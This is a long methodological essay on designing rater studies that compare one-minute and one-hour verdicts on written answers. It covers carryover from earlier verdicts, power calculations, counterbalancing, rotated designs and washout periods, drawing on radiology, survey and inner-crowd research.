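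The team can test for a change of standard by including some answers that raters would learn nothing more about in an hour, such as one-line answers to simple sums. If the hour group marks these lower too, part of the shift on the other answers probably comes from raters using the scale more strictly.

Repeat raters may keep a steadier scale, but they know what changed between rounds and may guess that the team expects stricter verdicts. Greenwald calls heightened awareness of such differences *sensitisation*. It can make repeat raters change their verdicts too much, whereas copying their earlier verdicts makes them change too little. List notes that people nearly always appear more responsive to prices when each person faces several prices than when each group faces only one.

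List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among those who saw only one version, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. List treats this as a clear case of one judgement affecting another. But each design had only 50 people, and if half of those who saw one version saw the $250 lie, the 36% is nine people out of 25. The 18-point gap could then be due to chance.

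Fresh raters are also affected by context, because people adapt to a condition even when it is the only one they meet. Greenwald gives the example of a reaction-time experiment in which the signal always comes after the same delay, so people learn to be ready at that moment. Similarly, raters who do only hour-long checks may come to expect errors, which could make their verdicts harsher than those of someone who does one such check a month.

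Dropouts are a more practical threat. Isler and Yilmaz lost one person out of 203 from a group with no extra task, 5% of those who had to explain each answer, and about a third of those who first had to write eight sentences about a time when intuition had served them well. An hour of checking would presumably drive away more people than a minute of reading. Suppose a third of the raters leave, and they would have accepted 55% of the answers while the rest accept 40%. The team would then report a 20-point fall instead of 15. The team can reduce this risk by recruiting everyone for an hour and assigning effort levels only after they have agreed.

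Dropout is also a problem when the same raters judge at every effort level. Those who return for the hour-long judgment can still be compared with their own earlier judgments, but they may be more patient or more committed than those who don't return.

### How many raters each design needs

Researchers often reuse raters because it saves money. Isler and Yilmaz recommend asking people twice when research funds are limited, since comparing each person's two answers gives a test more statistical power. Carryover can greatly reduce this saving.

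Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall in acceptance from 60% to 45%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each rater judges one answer, and the verdicts of different raters are independent. The significance level and power enter the formulas as (1.960 + 0.842)², or about 7.85. With fresh raters at two levels, the number needed at each level is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

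With repeat raters, the calculation uses the flip rate *f* and the net shift *d*. Each rater's change is −1, 0 or +1, so its variance is *f* − *d*². Without carryover, *f* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.15:

*n* = 7.85 × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*² = 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.0225) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

So 97 repeat raters could replace 340 fresh ones, a ratio of 3.5. List reports that separate groups need four to eight times as many people in certain cases. When variances are equal, the ratio is 2 / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two results. Ratios of four to eight therefore correspond to correlations of 0.50 to 0.75, while the correlation in the running example is only 0.43.

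With a copying share of 0.40, the flip rate falls to 0.18 and the net shift to 0.09:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.18 − 0.0081) / 0.0081 ≈ 167

The team now needs almost as many repeat raters as it would need fresh raters at each level. Each repeat rater spends a minute on one judgment and an hour on the other, so the total rating time is also about the same, at 170 hours against 173. The team still recruits and trains fewer people. But if it planned for 97 raters because it expected no carryover, its chance of detecting the change would be about 57% instead of 80%.

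A pilot study with repeat raters may hide this problem. When raters copy their first verdicts, the correlation between first and second verdicts rises from 0.43 to 0.65, which would make repeat raters look nearly six times as efficient as fresh ones. They are actually twice as efficient, because copying also shrinks the change the team is trying to detect.

Adding repeat raters doesn't remove the bias, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in acceptance would be about 3 to 15 points with 167 repeat raters and about 6 to 12 points with 1,000, which would exclude the correct figure.

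The team could reduce the hours that fresh raters need by putting more people in the one-minute group, because one-minute verdicts take so little time. With 750 people at one minute and 98 at an hour, it would have the same chance of detecting the change with about 111 hours of work. That is close to the 99 hours needed for repeat raters without carryover, although the team would have to recruit 848 people. If it pays mainly for raters' time, it has little reason to use repeat raters and risk their copying earlier verdicts.

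All of these figures rise if each rater judges many answers, because one person's slant then affects many verdicts. Raters could also follow a rotated design, working at both effort levels but on different answers at each. This would balance their slants without anyone judging an answer twice.

### Using repeat and fresh raters together

A team that wants to know both how individuals change and how far carryover distorts those changes can use repeat raters and fresh ones. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed the classic version of this design in 1949. Quantifying Health's *Solomon Four-Group Design* explains that some people receive a treatment and others don't, and that within each condition, some are measured before and after and others only after.

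In an effort study, the early measurement is a one-minute verdict and the treatment is an hour of checking. If the copying model holds with a copying share of 0.40, the four groups' final acceptance rates would be as follows.

| Time for the final judgement | Judged the answer before | Never judged it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 51% | 45% |
| One minute | 60% | 60% |

The team can leave out the people who judge once for a minute and use the repeat raters' first verdicts instead, if expecting a second round doesn't affect those verdicts. The people who judge twice, for a minute each time, show how many verdicts change without added effort.

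By the formula for comparing repeat and fresh raters, the 6-point gap in the top row gives back the copying share of 0.40. Unfortunately, the team needs far more people to detect a 6-point gap than a 15-point one. The number in each of the two hour-long groups is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.06² ≈ 1,085

That means about 2,190 hours of rating, compared with 173 hours to detect the effect of effort. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the copying share would run from about 0.20 to 0.60. With 170 people per group, it would run from below zero to about 0.90, which is why the existing experiments are so inconclusive. To detect the small difference between Isler and Yilmaz's repeat and fresh groups when both only had to wait, researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group instead of about 200.

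With 170 people per group, failing to find carryover doesn't justify combining repeat and fresh raters to get a more precise estimate, because the test would miss a 6-point gap about 80% of the time. If it missed the gap, the team would average 51% and 45% and report that acceptance had fallen by 12 points.

The gap also disappears when opposite changes cancel out. Suppose an hour of uninfluenced work would turn 15% of verdicts from accept to reject and another 15% from reject to accept, leaving acceptance at 60%. If repeat raters copied 40% of their earlier verdicts, their flip rate would fall from 30% to 18%, but they and the fresh raters would both accept 60%. The formula for *c* would then divide zero by zero, however many people took part.

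### Comparing answer by answer

If some answers look better after checking and others look worse, the team can recover the copying share by keeping them apart. Suppose raters accept every answer 60% of the time after a minute. After an hour, fresh raters accept half of the answers 90% of the time and the rest 30% of the time, so the average is still 60%. With a copying share of 0.40, repeat raters would accept 78% and 42%. The formula now works for each half:

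(0.78 − 0.90) / (0.60 − 0.90) = 0.40 and (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.40

Repeat raters fall 12 points short on both halves, and the team could detect this shortfall with about 195 people per group. This is far fewer than 1,085 because checking moves each answer by 30 points, while the average in the running example moves by only 15.

The team should sort the answers using one batch of fresh raters and make the comparison using another. If it uses the same verdicts for both, an answer that a few lenient raters happened to accept will be counted as improved, and the fresh group's change will look larger than it is. The repeat raters' change will then look too small by comparison, even if none of them copied their earlier verdicts. Five fresh raters per answer would put more than nine in ten of these answers in the right half.

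This comparison still fails if raters disagree about the same answer. After an hour of review, one rater might switch to accepting it for its thoroughness while another switches to rejecting it for its length, leaving its acceptance rate unchanged.

### Randomising the first impression

The team can avoid this problem by randomly assigning raters to a favorable or unfavorable first impression. One group might spend the first minute reading the best paragraph of each answer, and another group the worst. Everyone then gets the full answer and an hour to check it. If the first minute has no lasting influence, the groups should end up with the same acceptance rate, whether or not changes in their verdicts cancel out.

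Suppose the groups accept 80% and 40% after the minute, and uninfluenced raters would accept 45% after the hour. If 40% of second verdicts are copies, the groups finish at 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 45% = 59% and 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 45% = 43%. The copying share is the gap that remains, divided by the gap at the start:

*c* = (0.59 − 0.43) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.40

About 150 people per group would be enough to detect the 16-point gap. The two groups don't show what fresh raters would conclude after an hour, so the team would need a fresh group to measure that.

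Liu and colleagues used a form of this design when they randomly chose which reviewers first saw the frozen graph, although their other group reviewed the paper only once. Everyone must finish with the same material, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the paper. Liu and colleagues considered answering each reviewer's own criticisms, as real authors do, but the replies would have differed in strength, and the corrected paper might have been worse than the one the control group saw. After the study, they asked reviewers whether they had suspected deception, and didn't have to exclude anyone for guessing the aim.

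The paragraphs would be a less clean manipulation than a broken web page, because someone who started with the worst paragraph may have found a real error there that the other group could miss even in an hour. The team would then count useful knowledge as copying. The team could reduce this problem by using paragraphs that differ in polish but not in accuracy.

The estimate also combines the effect of forming an impression with the effect of recording a verdict. The team can separate them by having a random half of each group record nothing after the minute. Any gap among these people comes from the impression alone, and that kind of persistence is part of ordinary deliberation. The additional gap among those who recorded a verdict comes from recording it.

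Raters who reverse a verdict only because someone asked again would lower the estimated copying share. If 20% copy and 10% reverse, the remaining gap is 10% of the original one, so the team would estimate that only 10% copy.

### Choosing a design

List advises researchers to choose case by case and never to trade a valid estimate for extra power or information. For the study of written answers, that favours using fresh raters to estimate acceptance rates, with more of them at one minute than at an hour. Repeat raters are worth adding if the team needs to follow individual changes or will use repeat raters in practice. If the team wants to measure carryover, randomising the first impression takes far less work than comparing overall acceptance rates.

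The figures below count only the rating time needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effects in the examples, and assume one answer per rater.

| Design | What the team can learn | Main source of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-rater escalation | Where people end up after judging before, and how many change their verdicts | Copying, needless reversals, and guesses about what the team expects | 97 people and 99 hours without carryover; 167 people and 170 hours with a copying share of 0.40 |
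| Fresh raters at each level | The net shift, and limits on the flip rate | Different use of the scale, and more dropouts at higher effort | 340 people and 173 hours in equal groups; 848 people and 111 hours with more people at one minute |
| Repeat and fresh raters, overall rates | The net shift and an estimate of the copying share | Changes in opposite directions hide copying | 2,170 people and about 2,190 hours |
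| Repeat and fresh raters, answer by answer | The copying share, even if some answers rise and others fall | Raters who move in opposite directions on the same answer hide copying | 390 people and about 390 hours, plus the work of sorting the answers |
| Randomised first impression | How much of a first leaning survives the hour | The first minute may teach the groups different things, and reversals offset copies | 300 people and about 305 hours |

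## Can counterbalancing remove carryover when effort cannot be undone?

Researchers who test the same people under several conditions often use *counterbalancing*, which means varying the order so that no condition always comes second. In a medical *crossover trial*, for example, half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take B and then A. In an effort study, half the raters would judge the answers for a minute and later for an hour, and the other half would start with the hour. Averaging the results from the two orders can remove the effects of practice and fatigue, but not raters' tendency to repeat their own verdicts.

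### What cancels and what doesn't

Counterbalancing works when coming second has the same effect on every condition. Suppose raters accept 15 percentage points fewer answers when they spend an hour rather than a minute, and fatigue lowers acceptance by another 5 points in whichever round comes second. The measured drop is then 20 points when the hour comes second and 10 when it comes first, which averages to the correct 15. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, show that any change over time unrelated to the treatment cancels in this way.

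Counterbalancing doesn't cancel the effect of copying, because copying makes the two effort levels look more alike in both orders. Raters who start with the one-minute judgment copy some of their lenient verdicts into the one-hour judgment, so they accept 51% there instead of 45%. Raters who start with the one-hour judgment copy some of their strict verdicts into the one-minute judgment, so they accept 0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 60% = 54% there instead of 60%.

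| Type of carryover | Order | Accepted after a minute | Accepted after an hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue: 5 points off the second round | Minute first | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| | Hour first | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| | Average | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 points |
| Copying: 40% of second verdicts | Minute first | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| | Hour first | 54% | 45% | 9 points |
| | Average | 57% | 48% | 9 points |

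With a copying share of *c*, each order shows only (1 − *c*) of the true difference, and so does their average. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which the average of the two orders equals the true effect plus half the difference between their carryovers. Here, copying adds 6 points in the hour condition and subtracts 6 in the minute condition, a difference of 12. Half of that is 6, so the average shows a 9-point fall when the true fall is 15.

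Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, state that carryover cancels only if its average is the same in both orders. Raters who copy 40% of their verdicts in both orders do not meet this condition, because the carryover is +6 points in one order and −6 in the other. Goodwin, in *Control Problems in Experimental Research*, explains that counterbalancing normally works better for progressive effects, such as practice and fatigue, than for carryover from a particular condition.

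Survey experiments suggest that this shrinkage occurs. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on three samples with a total of 13,163 Americans. In three experiments, some people answered one version of a question and others answered both in random order. For example, people supported spending on "assistance to the poor" more than spending on "welfare". In one sample, the gap was 20 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw one version and 16 points among people who saw both.

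In seven of the nine comparisons, the effect was smaller among people who saw both versions. On average it shrank by 15%, which could be chance. Without one outlier, in which the effect grew by 77%, the average reduction was 23% and statistically significant. However, dropping a result after seeing it makes that figure less trustworthy. In the copying model, these reductions imply copying shares of 15% and 23%. The questions were also slightly different the second time, whereas a rater in an effort study would see exactly the same answer again.

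Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking people twice in most survey experiments because the estimates become much more precise. This is reasonable when researchers mainly want to know whether an effect exists. Shi and Ye find that carryover of this kind makes an effect look too small but doesn't raise the risk of a false positive when researchers test for an effect in one direction. But a team checking whether verdicts are settling also needs to know how large the change is.

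### An hour of checking can't be undone

Even raters who don't copy can't give a genuine one-minute verdict after an hour of checking, because they already know about any false claims they found. The example has so far assumed that they can.

*Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) warns against crossover designs when a treatment substantially changes the patient's initial condition. The designs suit migraine or asthma, where a treatment moderates the disease and the patient can then try another. A patient cured by surgery can't try the alternative. An hour of checking is more like surgery, because the rater can't then judge the item as if they hadn't checked it.

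Suppose raters never copy their earlier verdicts but keep everything they learned during the hour-long judgment. Those who start with the one-minute judgment accept 60% of items and then 45%, which is the correct 15-point fall. Those who start with the hour-long judgment accept 45% both times. Averaging the two orders gives a fall of 7.5 points, half the true figure, so adding the second order makes a correct estimate wrong. If raters who start with the one-minute judgment also copy 40% of their first verdicts, the falls are 9 and 0 points, and the average is 4.5.

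The two orders also measure different things. If raters judge an item for a minute first and don't change their verdict after an hour, they may be repeating a hasty judgement. If they spend the hour first, they may keep their verdict because they are sensibly using what they already know.

Psychologists use the term *asymmetric transfer* when doing one task before another has a different effect from doing them in the reverse order. *Design considerations for contextual interference studies* (2001) cites the psychologist Poulton and describes asymmetric transfer as a possible source of bias in any design that uses the same people in every condition. According to Greenwald, Poulton advised researchers to avoid such designs or back them up with separate groups. Greenwald thought this warning was too strong, but agreed that counterbalancing is only a partial remedy because interference may run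 in only one direction.

Asymmetric transfer can make the worse condition look better. In an example from the tutorial *Carryover Effects (3 of 4)*, people score 8 in condition A and 5 in condition B when each comes first. Coming second adds 2 points to A and 10 to B. Averaged over both orders, A scores 9 and B scores 10, so B looks 1 point better instead of 3 points worse. Copying alone can shrink the average difference to zero but can't reverse it.

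### Can the team test for carryover first?

The raters' first verdicts are free of carryover. Half come from people who spent a minute on the answers and half from people who spent an hour, so comparing the two halves amounts to a fresh-rater design. The team has to decide whether to use the second verdicts as well.

One long-standing procedure is to test for carryover and use both rounds only if the test finds none. The test adds up each rater's two verdicts and compares the totals between the orders. In the fatigue case, it correctly finds no carryover, because the acceptance rates add up to 100 in both orders (60 + 40 and 55 + 45). In the copying case, it should find carryover, because the rates add up to 111 when the one-minute judgment comes first and 99 when the one-hour judgment does.

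The test for copying needs far more raters than the comparison it is meant to protect. In the running example, the team needs about 170 raters in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of effort from first verdicts alone, but about 890 in each order for the same chance of detecting the copying. With 170 in each order, the team would miss the copying 77% of the time. It would then average the two orders and typically report a fall of about 9 points.

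Liu and Zhang reach the same conclusion for survey experiments. Using figures from an earlier study of the "welfare" question, they calculate that if the two carryovers differed by 0.19 points on a three-point scale, the procedure's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect only 43% of the time. They advise researchers to explain why carryover should be about equal in both orders, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the study's conclusion. Equal carryover is hard to justify in an effort study, because there are good reasons to expect the two carryovers to have opposite signs.

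### Why radiologists recommend counterbalancing

Haygood and Evans nevertheless recommend counterbalancing as the simplest protection against memory in radiology experiments, and consider it more important than a gap between readings. Their advice is for studies that compare two ways of viewing the same images, such as two displays. If half the radiologists use each display first, they argue, any advantage from memory will be the same for both displays.

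Haygood describes how this advantage can arise. She was looking for lung nodules on radiographs as a participant in a colleague's experiment. After finding two on one image, she recognised it and remembered marking three, so she kept looking until she found the third. Her memory would have helped whichever display she was using second, much as practice does.

Suppose radiologists find 70% of nodules on one display and 60% on the other, and memory adds 5 points to the second reading. The better display leads by 5 points when it is read first and 15 when it is read second, and the average is the correct 10. If radiologists also copy 10% of their second readings from the first, the average lead shrinks to 9 points, but the better display still scores higher. Radiologists are poor at recognising images they have seen, so heavy copying seems unlikely. The advice to counterbalance is therefore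 sound for choosing a display, though less so for measuring how much better it is.

Counterbalancing doesn't remove carryover from a measure of stability. When radiologists copy their first reading, they agree with themselves more often whichever display comes first, so averaging the two orders removes none of the error.

Many radiology studies also fall short of the advice. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) reviewed 110 published experiments and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. Only 22 of these deliberately counterbalanced the conditions, while 15 showed at least one condition in the same position to everyone. They also note a lack of research on how well counterbalancing reduces memory bias, so the case for it rests mainly on the argument that the advantages should cancel out.

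### Rotating the items

Carryover is most harmful when raters judge the same answer twice. A rotated design avoids this by giving each rater different answers at each effort level. Polad applies the same idea to questionnaires in *Reducing Carryover Effects in Within-Subjects Designs*, splitting a psychological scale in half so that nobody answers the same question twice.

For a study with effort levels of one minute, ten minutes and an hour, the team would:

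1. Randomly divide the answers into three sets and the raters into three groups.
2. Give each group one set for a minute per answer, another for ten minutes and the third for an hour.
3. Rotate the sets, so that each one gets a different effort level from each group.
4. Average all the verdicts at each level and compare the averages.

With 30 raters and 12 answers, each rater would judge four answers at each level, which would take about 4 hours and 45 minutes. Every answer would get ten verdicts at each level, all from people who had never judged it before.

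The smallest version has three raters and three answers. In the table, compared with rater 2, rater 1 is 6 points more generous and rater 3 is 6 points harsher. Answer A is 10 points better than B, which is 10 points better than C. Ten minutes of checking lowers a score by 4 points, and an hour lowers it by 10.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | One minute: 76 | Ten minutes: 62 | One hour: 46 |
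| Rater 2 | Ten minutes: 66 | One hour: 50 | One minute: 50 |
| Rater 3 | One hour: 54 | One minute: 54 | Ten minutes: 40 |

Rater 1's scores fall by 30 points between the minute and the hour, but 20 of those points are lost because C is a worse answer than A. Averaging the scores at each effort level removes this problem, because every rater and every answer appears exactly once at each level. The average score is 60 after a minute, 56 after ten minutes and 50 after an hour, which gives the correct falls of 4 and 10 points from the one-minute score.

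The team should also account for differences between raters and between answers when it calculates its margin of error. The three one-minute scores range from 50 to 76 only because of these differences, and an analysis that ignored them would treat the whole range as noise. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, report that researchers rarely analyse such designs in the best way and so lose statistical power.

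Three raters would be too few in practice, because a rater may especially like one answer. If rater 1 gave A another 12 points for its style, the one-minute average would rise by 4, and spending an hour instead of a minute would seem to lower scores by 14 points instead of 10. With many raters and randomly assigned answers, such preferences should largely average out.

### Habits that raters carry between levels

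Rotation prevents raters from copying a verdict on the same answer, but they can still carry habits from one effort level to the next. Someone who has spent an hour on each of several answers may learn which claims tend to be false and check those first when given only a minute for a new answer. Ho and Min describe a similar problem in a problem-solving experiment, where a useful prompt in the first session could change how people approach later problems.

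Suppose raters normally accept 60% of new answers after a minute and 45% after an hour. If they have just finished a round of hour-long checks, they accept only 54% after a minute. When half the raters do the hour first, the one-minute average is 57%, so the measured drop is 12 points instead of 15. The team can check for this by comparing only the verdicts from each rater's first effort level, when no habits could have carried over from another level. That comparison uses fewer verdicts, so it is less precise.

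Habits can also make careful work worse. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which some participants switched from a monthly vaginal ring to daily pills. They might have found the pills especially burdensome because the ring had needed almost no effort. Shi and Ye call this *behavioural carryover*, and note that a break between treatments may not remove it. Raters used to deciding in a minute may similarly find it hard to keep checking for an hour.

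The order of the effort levels therefore matters even though nobody sees an answer twice. If the three raters in the table worked from left to right, none of them would go straight from a minute to an hour. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) shows how to arrange conditions so that each one follows every other equally often. This takes all six possible orders with three effort levels, but can take as few as four orders with four levels. The team can then estimate how much the preceding level affects verdicts and adjust for it. The adjustment will be wrong if the effect depends on the next level, for example if an hour of checking improves the quick verdicts that follow but makes no difference to ten-minute ones.

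Training can reduce the problem before the study begins. Greenwald suggests having people practise extensively until their performance levels off, then counterbalancing the conditions. Raters could practise at all three levels on answers the team won't use in the study. The results would then describe experienced raters, so a team that wants to know how novices judge should use fresh raters at each level.

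Within each session, the team should give every rater the answers in a different random order. Haygood and Evans recommend shuffling partly because people remember the first and last items in a list best, and because recognising one image can help them recognise the next. These memory effects don't matter much when raters see each answer only once, but raters may still change how they work during a long session. Haygood and Evans describe a reanalysis of six radiology studies, four of which had recorded the time spent on each case. In all four, radiologists sped up during the session. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, they also either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end, which didn't happen in sessions of 27 or 50. If an answer always came last, raters' verdicts on it would partly reflect these changes.

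Haygood and Evans also warn that some random-number generators produce the same list every time, which would give everyone the same order. Mixing the three effort levels within one session would spread the drift more evenly across them, but raters would have to keep switching between quick and careful work. Separate sessions for each level, in a balanced order, are probably better when the levels are as far apart as a minute and an hour.

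The main drawback of rotation is that, as with fresh raters, the team can only put limits on the flip rate. To observe flips as well, it can ask raters to judge a few of their one-minute answers again for an hour after they have finished everything else. As long as raters don't expect this, it can't affect their earlier verdicts.

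## How long should a retest wait, and what should it be compared with?

To count flips, a team has to show raters the same answer twice, but it can delay the second judgement until they have had time to forget the first. This is a *delayed retest*, and the gap is the *washout period*. Waiting weakens carryover, but it also gives raters time to change their judgements for reasons unrelated to effort. The team therefore needs a comparison group that judges the answer again after the same wait, but without extra effort.

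### How quickly a first verdict fades

Haygood and Evans describe an accident that shows why the gap matters. The researcher Kallergi asked two readers to interpret whole-body scans of thyroid cancer patients. She planned a gap before they read the cases again with high-resolution head and neck scans added. While she was out of town, the readers finished the second round within two days. They assured her they hadn't remembered the cases, but she persuaded them to wait a month and repeat the second round. The first two sets of readings were similar, and the third differed significantly from both.

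The second and third readings used the same scans, so the added scans can't explain why those two readings differed. The readers had probably carried their first readings into the second round without noticing. If so, carryover hid the effect of better information, which is the main worry about same-rater escalation. But there were only two readers, and neither reread the original scans after a month without the added ones. Some of their readings might have changed in that time even without the added scans.

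Conscious recognition seems to disappear within weeks if the first look is short. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016), 11 radiologists studied radiographs of bones and joints for three seconds each, knowing that a memory test would follow. When tested immediately, they told old images from new ones 72% of the time. When tested on a different set of images 27 to 68 days after studying it, they were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The experiment had only these two delays, so it doesn't show when recognition was lost. It is also weak evidence about how long a rater would remember an item after spending an hour on it. A team with three effort levels may need a longer gap after the ten-minute judgement than after the one-minute judgement.

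After much longer gaps, raters can fail to recognise even items they judged in their ordinary professional work. Haygood and Evans describe a study by Hardesty and others in which four radiologists read 33 mammograms, including 28 that one of the four had interpreted two to three years earlier. Only one radiologist recognised a case, and gave a different opinion on it the second time.

No single gap suits every item, however. Haygood reports that she has sometimes dictated a second report on an unremarkable chest radiograph moments after the first without realising it. But she recognised a forearm radiograph after four years because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel for the bone's blood supply.

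Haygood and Evans advise that three or four weeks is most likely adequate and that anything over seven weeks is probably unnecessary. The seven-week figure comes from the experiment by Evans and colleagues. The shorter figure is less secure because it rests on general research showing that most forgetting happens in the first month. Most researchers don't wait even three weeks. Of the 68 imaging experiments that Haygood and colleagues reviewed, 52 reported whether they had used a gap. The median was 14 days, and only seven experiments waited seven weeks or more. Some studies still use short gaps. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* reports that five emergency doctors assessed images on three monitors at one-week intervals, and defends the interval partly on grounds of feasibility.

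People remember fewer of their survey answers after four months than after 20 minutes, but they still remember some. Rettig and Struminskaya asked 3,809 members of the German panel to reproduce answers they had given about 120 days earlier. People said they remembered 31% of their answers, and they got 34% of those right, compared with 27% of the rest. By the copying formula, they actually remembered about 10% of the answers they claimed to remember, or 3% of all answers. For the same questions after 20 minutes, the figures were about 36% and 30%. About half of the people had already tried to reproduce their answers in the first survey, which may have helped them remember those answers later.

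Answers about beliefs showed the smallest memory effect after 20 minutes but the largest after four months, at 11 points, compared with about 6 for attitudes and 3 for behaviour. A verdict on whether an answer is accurate resembles a belief, so a team can't assume that the memory effect will fade first for such verdicts.

Rettig and Struminskaya also cite a study in which people trying to recall attitudes they had held more than ten years before adjusted their memories to fit their current attitudes. After a long gap, a rater who says "I remember rejecting this" may therefore be inferring the old verdict from the new one. In that case, a match between the two verdicts would not be evidence that the rater copied the first.

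The longest gaps come from pathology. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues had 48 trainee pathologists review images of ten breast biopsies, five of which they had seen 9 to 39 months earlier. Cases that were old for some trainees were new for others, so differences in difficulty between cases couldn't be mistaken for an effect of memory. The trainees took about as long over the old cases as the new ones, and reported similar confidence and difficulty. The same was true of those who had waited only 9 to 14 months.

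None of these measures captures the diagnosis itself, and a pathologist could work just as long, feel just as unsure and still lean towards the earlier diagnosis. But the result is evidence against one form of carryover, in which people put in less effort the second time. Repeat raters in the trick-question experiment did that within minutes, when they had to explain an answer they had already given.

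### What repeated guesses add

Recognition tests miss any influence that people don't notice. Repeated guesses can reveal some of it, because averaging two guesses improves accuracy less when they share an error than when their errors are unrelated. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had a lower mean squared error than the first guess alone, by 47 when the second guess was immediate and by 95 when it came three weeks later.

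In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again at once and 140 who waited three weeks. This time the improvement over the first guess was almost the same in both groups (48 and 50). The improvement over the second guess was larger after the delay (121 versus 73), but the researchers added that comparison after seeing the main result. They concluded that the evidence on delay was mixed.

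The two studies agree better on how far apart the guesses were, which matters more for carryover. For any two guesses, the error of their average follows from their separate errors and the gap between them:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (gap between the guesses)² / 4

The published errors imply that the typical (root mean square) gap between first and second guesses in the original study was 19 percentage points when people guessed again at once and 23 after three weeks. In the replication, the gaps were 16 and 19. In both studies, the gap was larger after a delay, as we would expect if the first guess's influence had faded. In the replication, the delayed second guesses were also noticeably worse than the first ones, which cancelled the benefit of their greater independence.

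The delay may not be the whole cause, because Steegen and colleagues didn't assign students to the two conditions at random. Those who guessed again at once worked in a supervised room, while the others worked online, were almost three years older on average and made better first guesses. Nobody in either condition could repeat a guess exactly, so these experiments can't show outright copying at any delay.

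van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, had far more data. In three successive years, visitors to a Dutch casino chain estimated the number of objects in a large transparent container, and the closest shared €100,000. About 60,000 players a year entered more than once. The correlation between a player's first two estimates was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. By the researchers' estimate, the part that depends on delay halves about every eight days.

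If the correlation starts at 0.80 and settles at 0.50, a half-life of eight days gives the following figures.

| Wait | Correlation between estimates | Share of the initial carryover left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% |
| One week | 0.66 | 55% |
| Two weeks | 0.59 | 30% |
| Four weeks | 0.53 | 9% |
| Seven weeks | 0.50 | 1% |

On these figures, almost a third of the carryover would remain after the two-week gap typical of imaging experiments, and 16% would remain after three weeks. The advice to wait three or four weeks therefore looks reasonable for quick judgements.

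But the players chose when to guess again, and those who came back after a month may have differed from those who filled in several estimates on one visit. Each competition also lasted only seven weeks, so any part of a first estimate's influence that fades over many months would look permanent in these data.

### A forgetful rater is not a second rater

The correlation in the casino data settled at 0.5 rather than zero because players had lasting tendencies to guess too high or too low. van Dolder and van den Assem divide each error into a part common to everyone, a personal bias present in all of a player's estimates, and noise that varies from one estimate to the next. Among players with at least five estimates, the variance of personal bias between people was about twice the variance of noise within a person.

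Averaging many estimates from one player removes the noise but leaves the personal bias. Averaging across players reduces both. The number of different people whose average would be as accurate as endless estimates from one person is

1 + (variance of noise / variance of personal bias) = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5

So one player guessing for ever is worth less than two players guessing once each.

Some of the "personal bias" in this calculation is carryover, since a passing error repeated a minute later looks like a lasting one. When the researchers allowed for an unlimited delay between estimates, the figure rose to between 1.75 and 1.99. That would mean noise varied almost as much as personal bias, but one person's estimates were still worth less than two people's.

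For the study of written answers, this means that after a long washout period, a rater can judge an answer again much as they would if seeing it for the first time. The wait can't remove the rater's own bias, so the team still needs other raters to find out whether careful people agree.

### What waiting costs

Long gaps add up when a study has several rounds. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, eight pathologists and trainees reviewed tissue slides in four sessions. The sessions had to be at least two weeks apart and averaged about six weeks apart. The study took about a year. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of similar work, found gaps ranging from a few days to many months. A study with four effort levels would have three gaps, so it would need 21 weeks of waiting if each gap were seven weeks and 27 months if each were nine months.

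Raters change in that time. The trainees Brunyé and colleagues studied had up to 39 more months of experience by the second round. Someone who rates factual answers might read a news story that settles a disputed claim, or become stricter after months of finding errors in other work. Suppose stricter standards alone would lower acceptance from 60% to 55%, and an hour of checking lowers it by another 15 points. The team would see acceptance fall from 60% to 40% and attribute all 20 points to the hour of checking.

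Changes of this kind are hard to distinguish from forgetting, because both make verdicts flip more often as the gap grows. In the German panel, people who said they didn't remember an answer reproduced it 44% of the time after 20 minutes and 27% of the time after four months. Some had probably changed their minds, while others had lost a vague sense of what they had said. The groups also differed, because few people said they had forgotten after 20 minutes, but most said so after four months.

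A team can detect some of the drift by asking fresh raters to make one-minute judgments of the answers at the start of the study, and another fresh group to do the same at the end. If the two groups' acceptance rates differ, general standards or public knowledge have probably shifted. This comparison won't detect changes peculiar to the repeat raters, such as what they have learned from months of rating.

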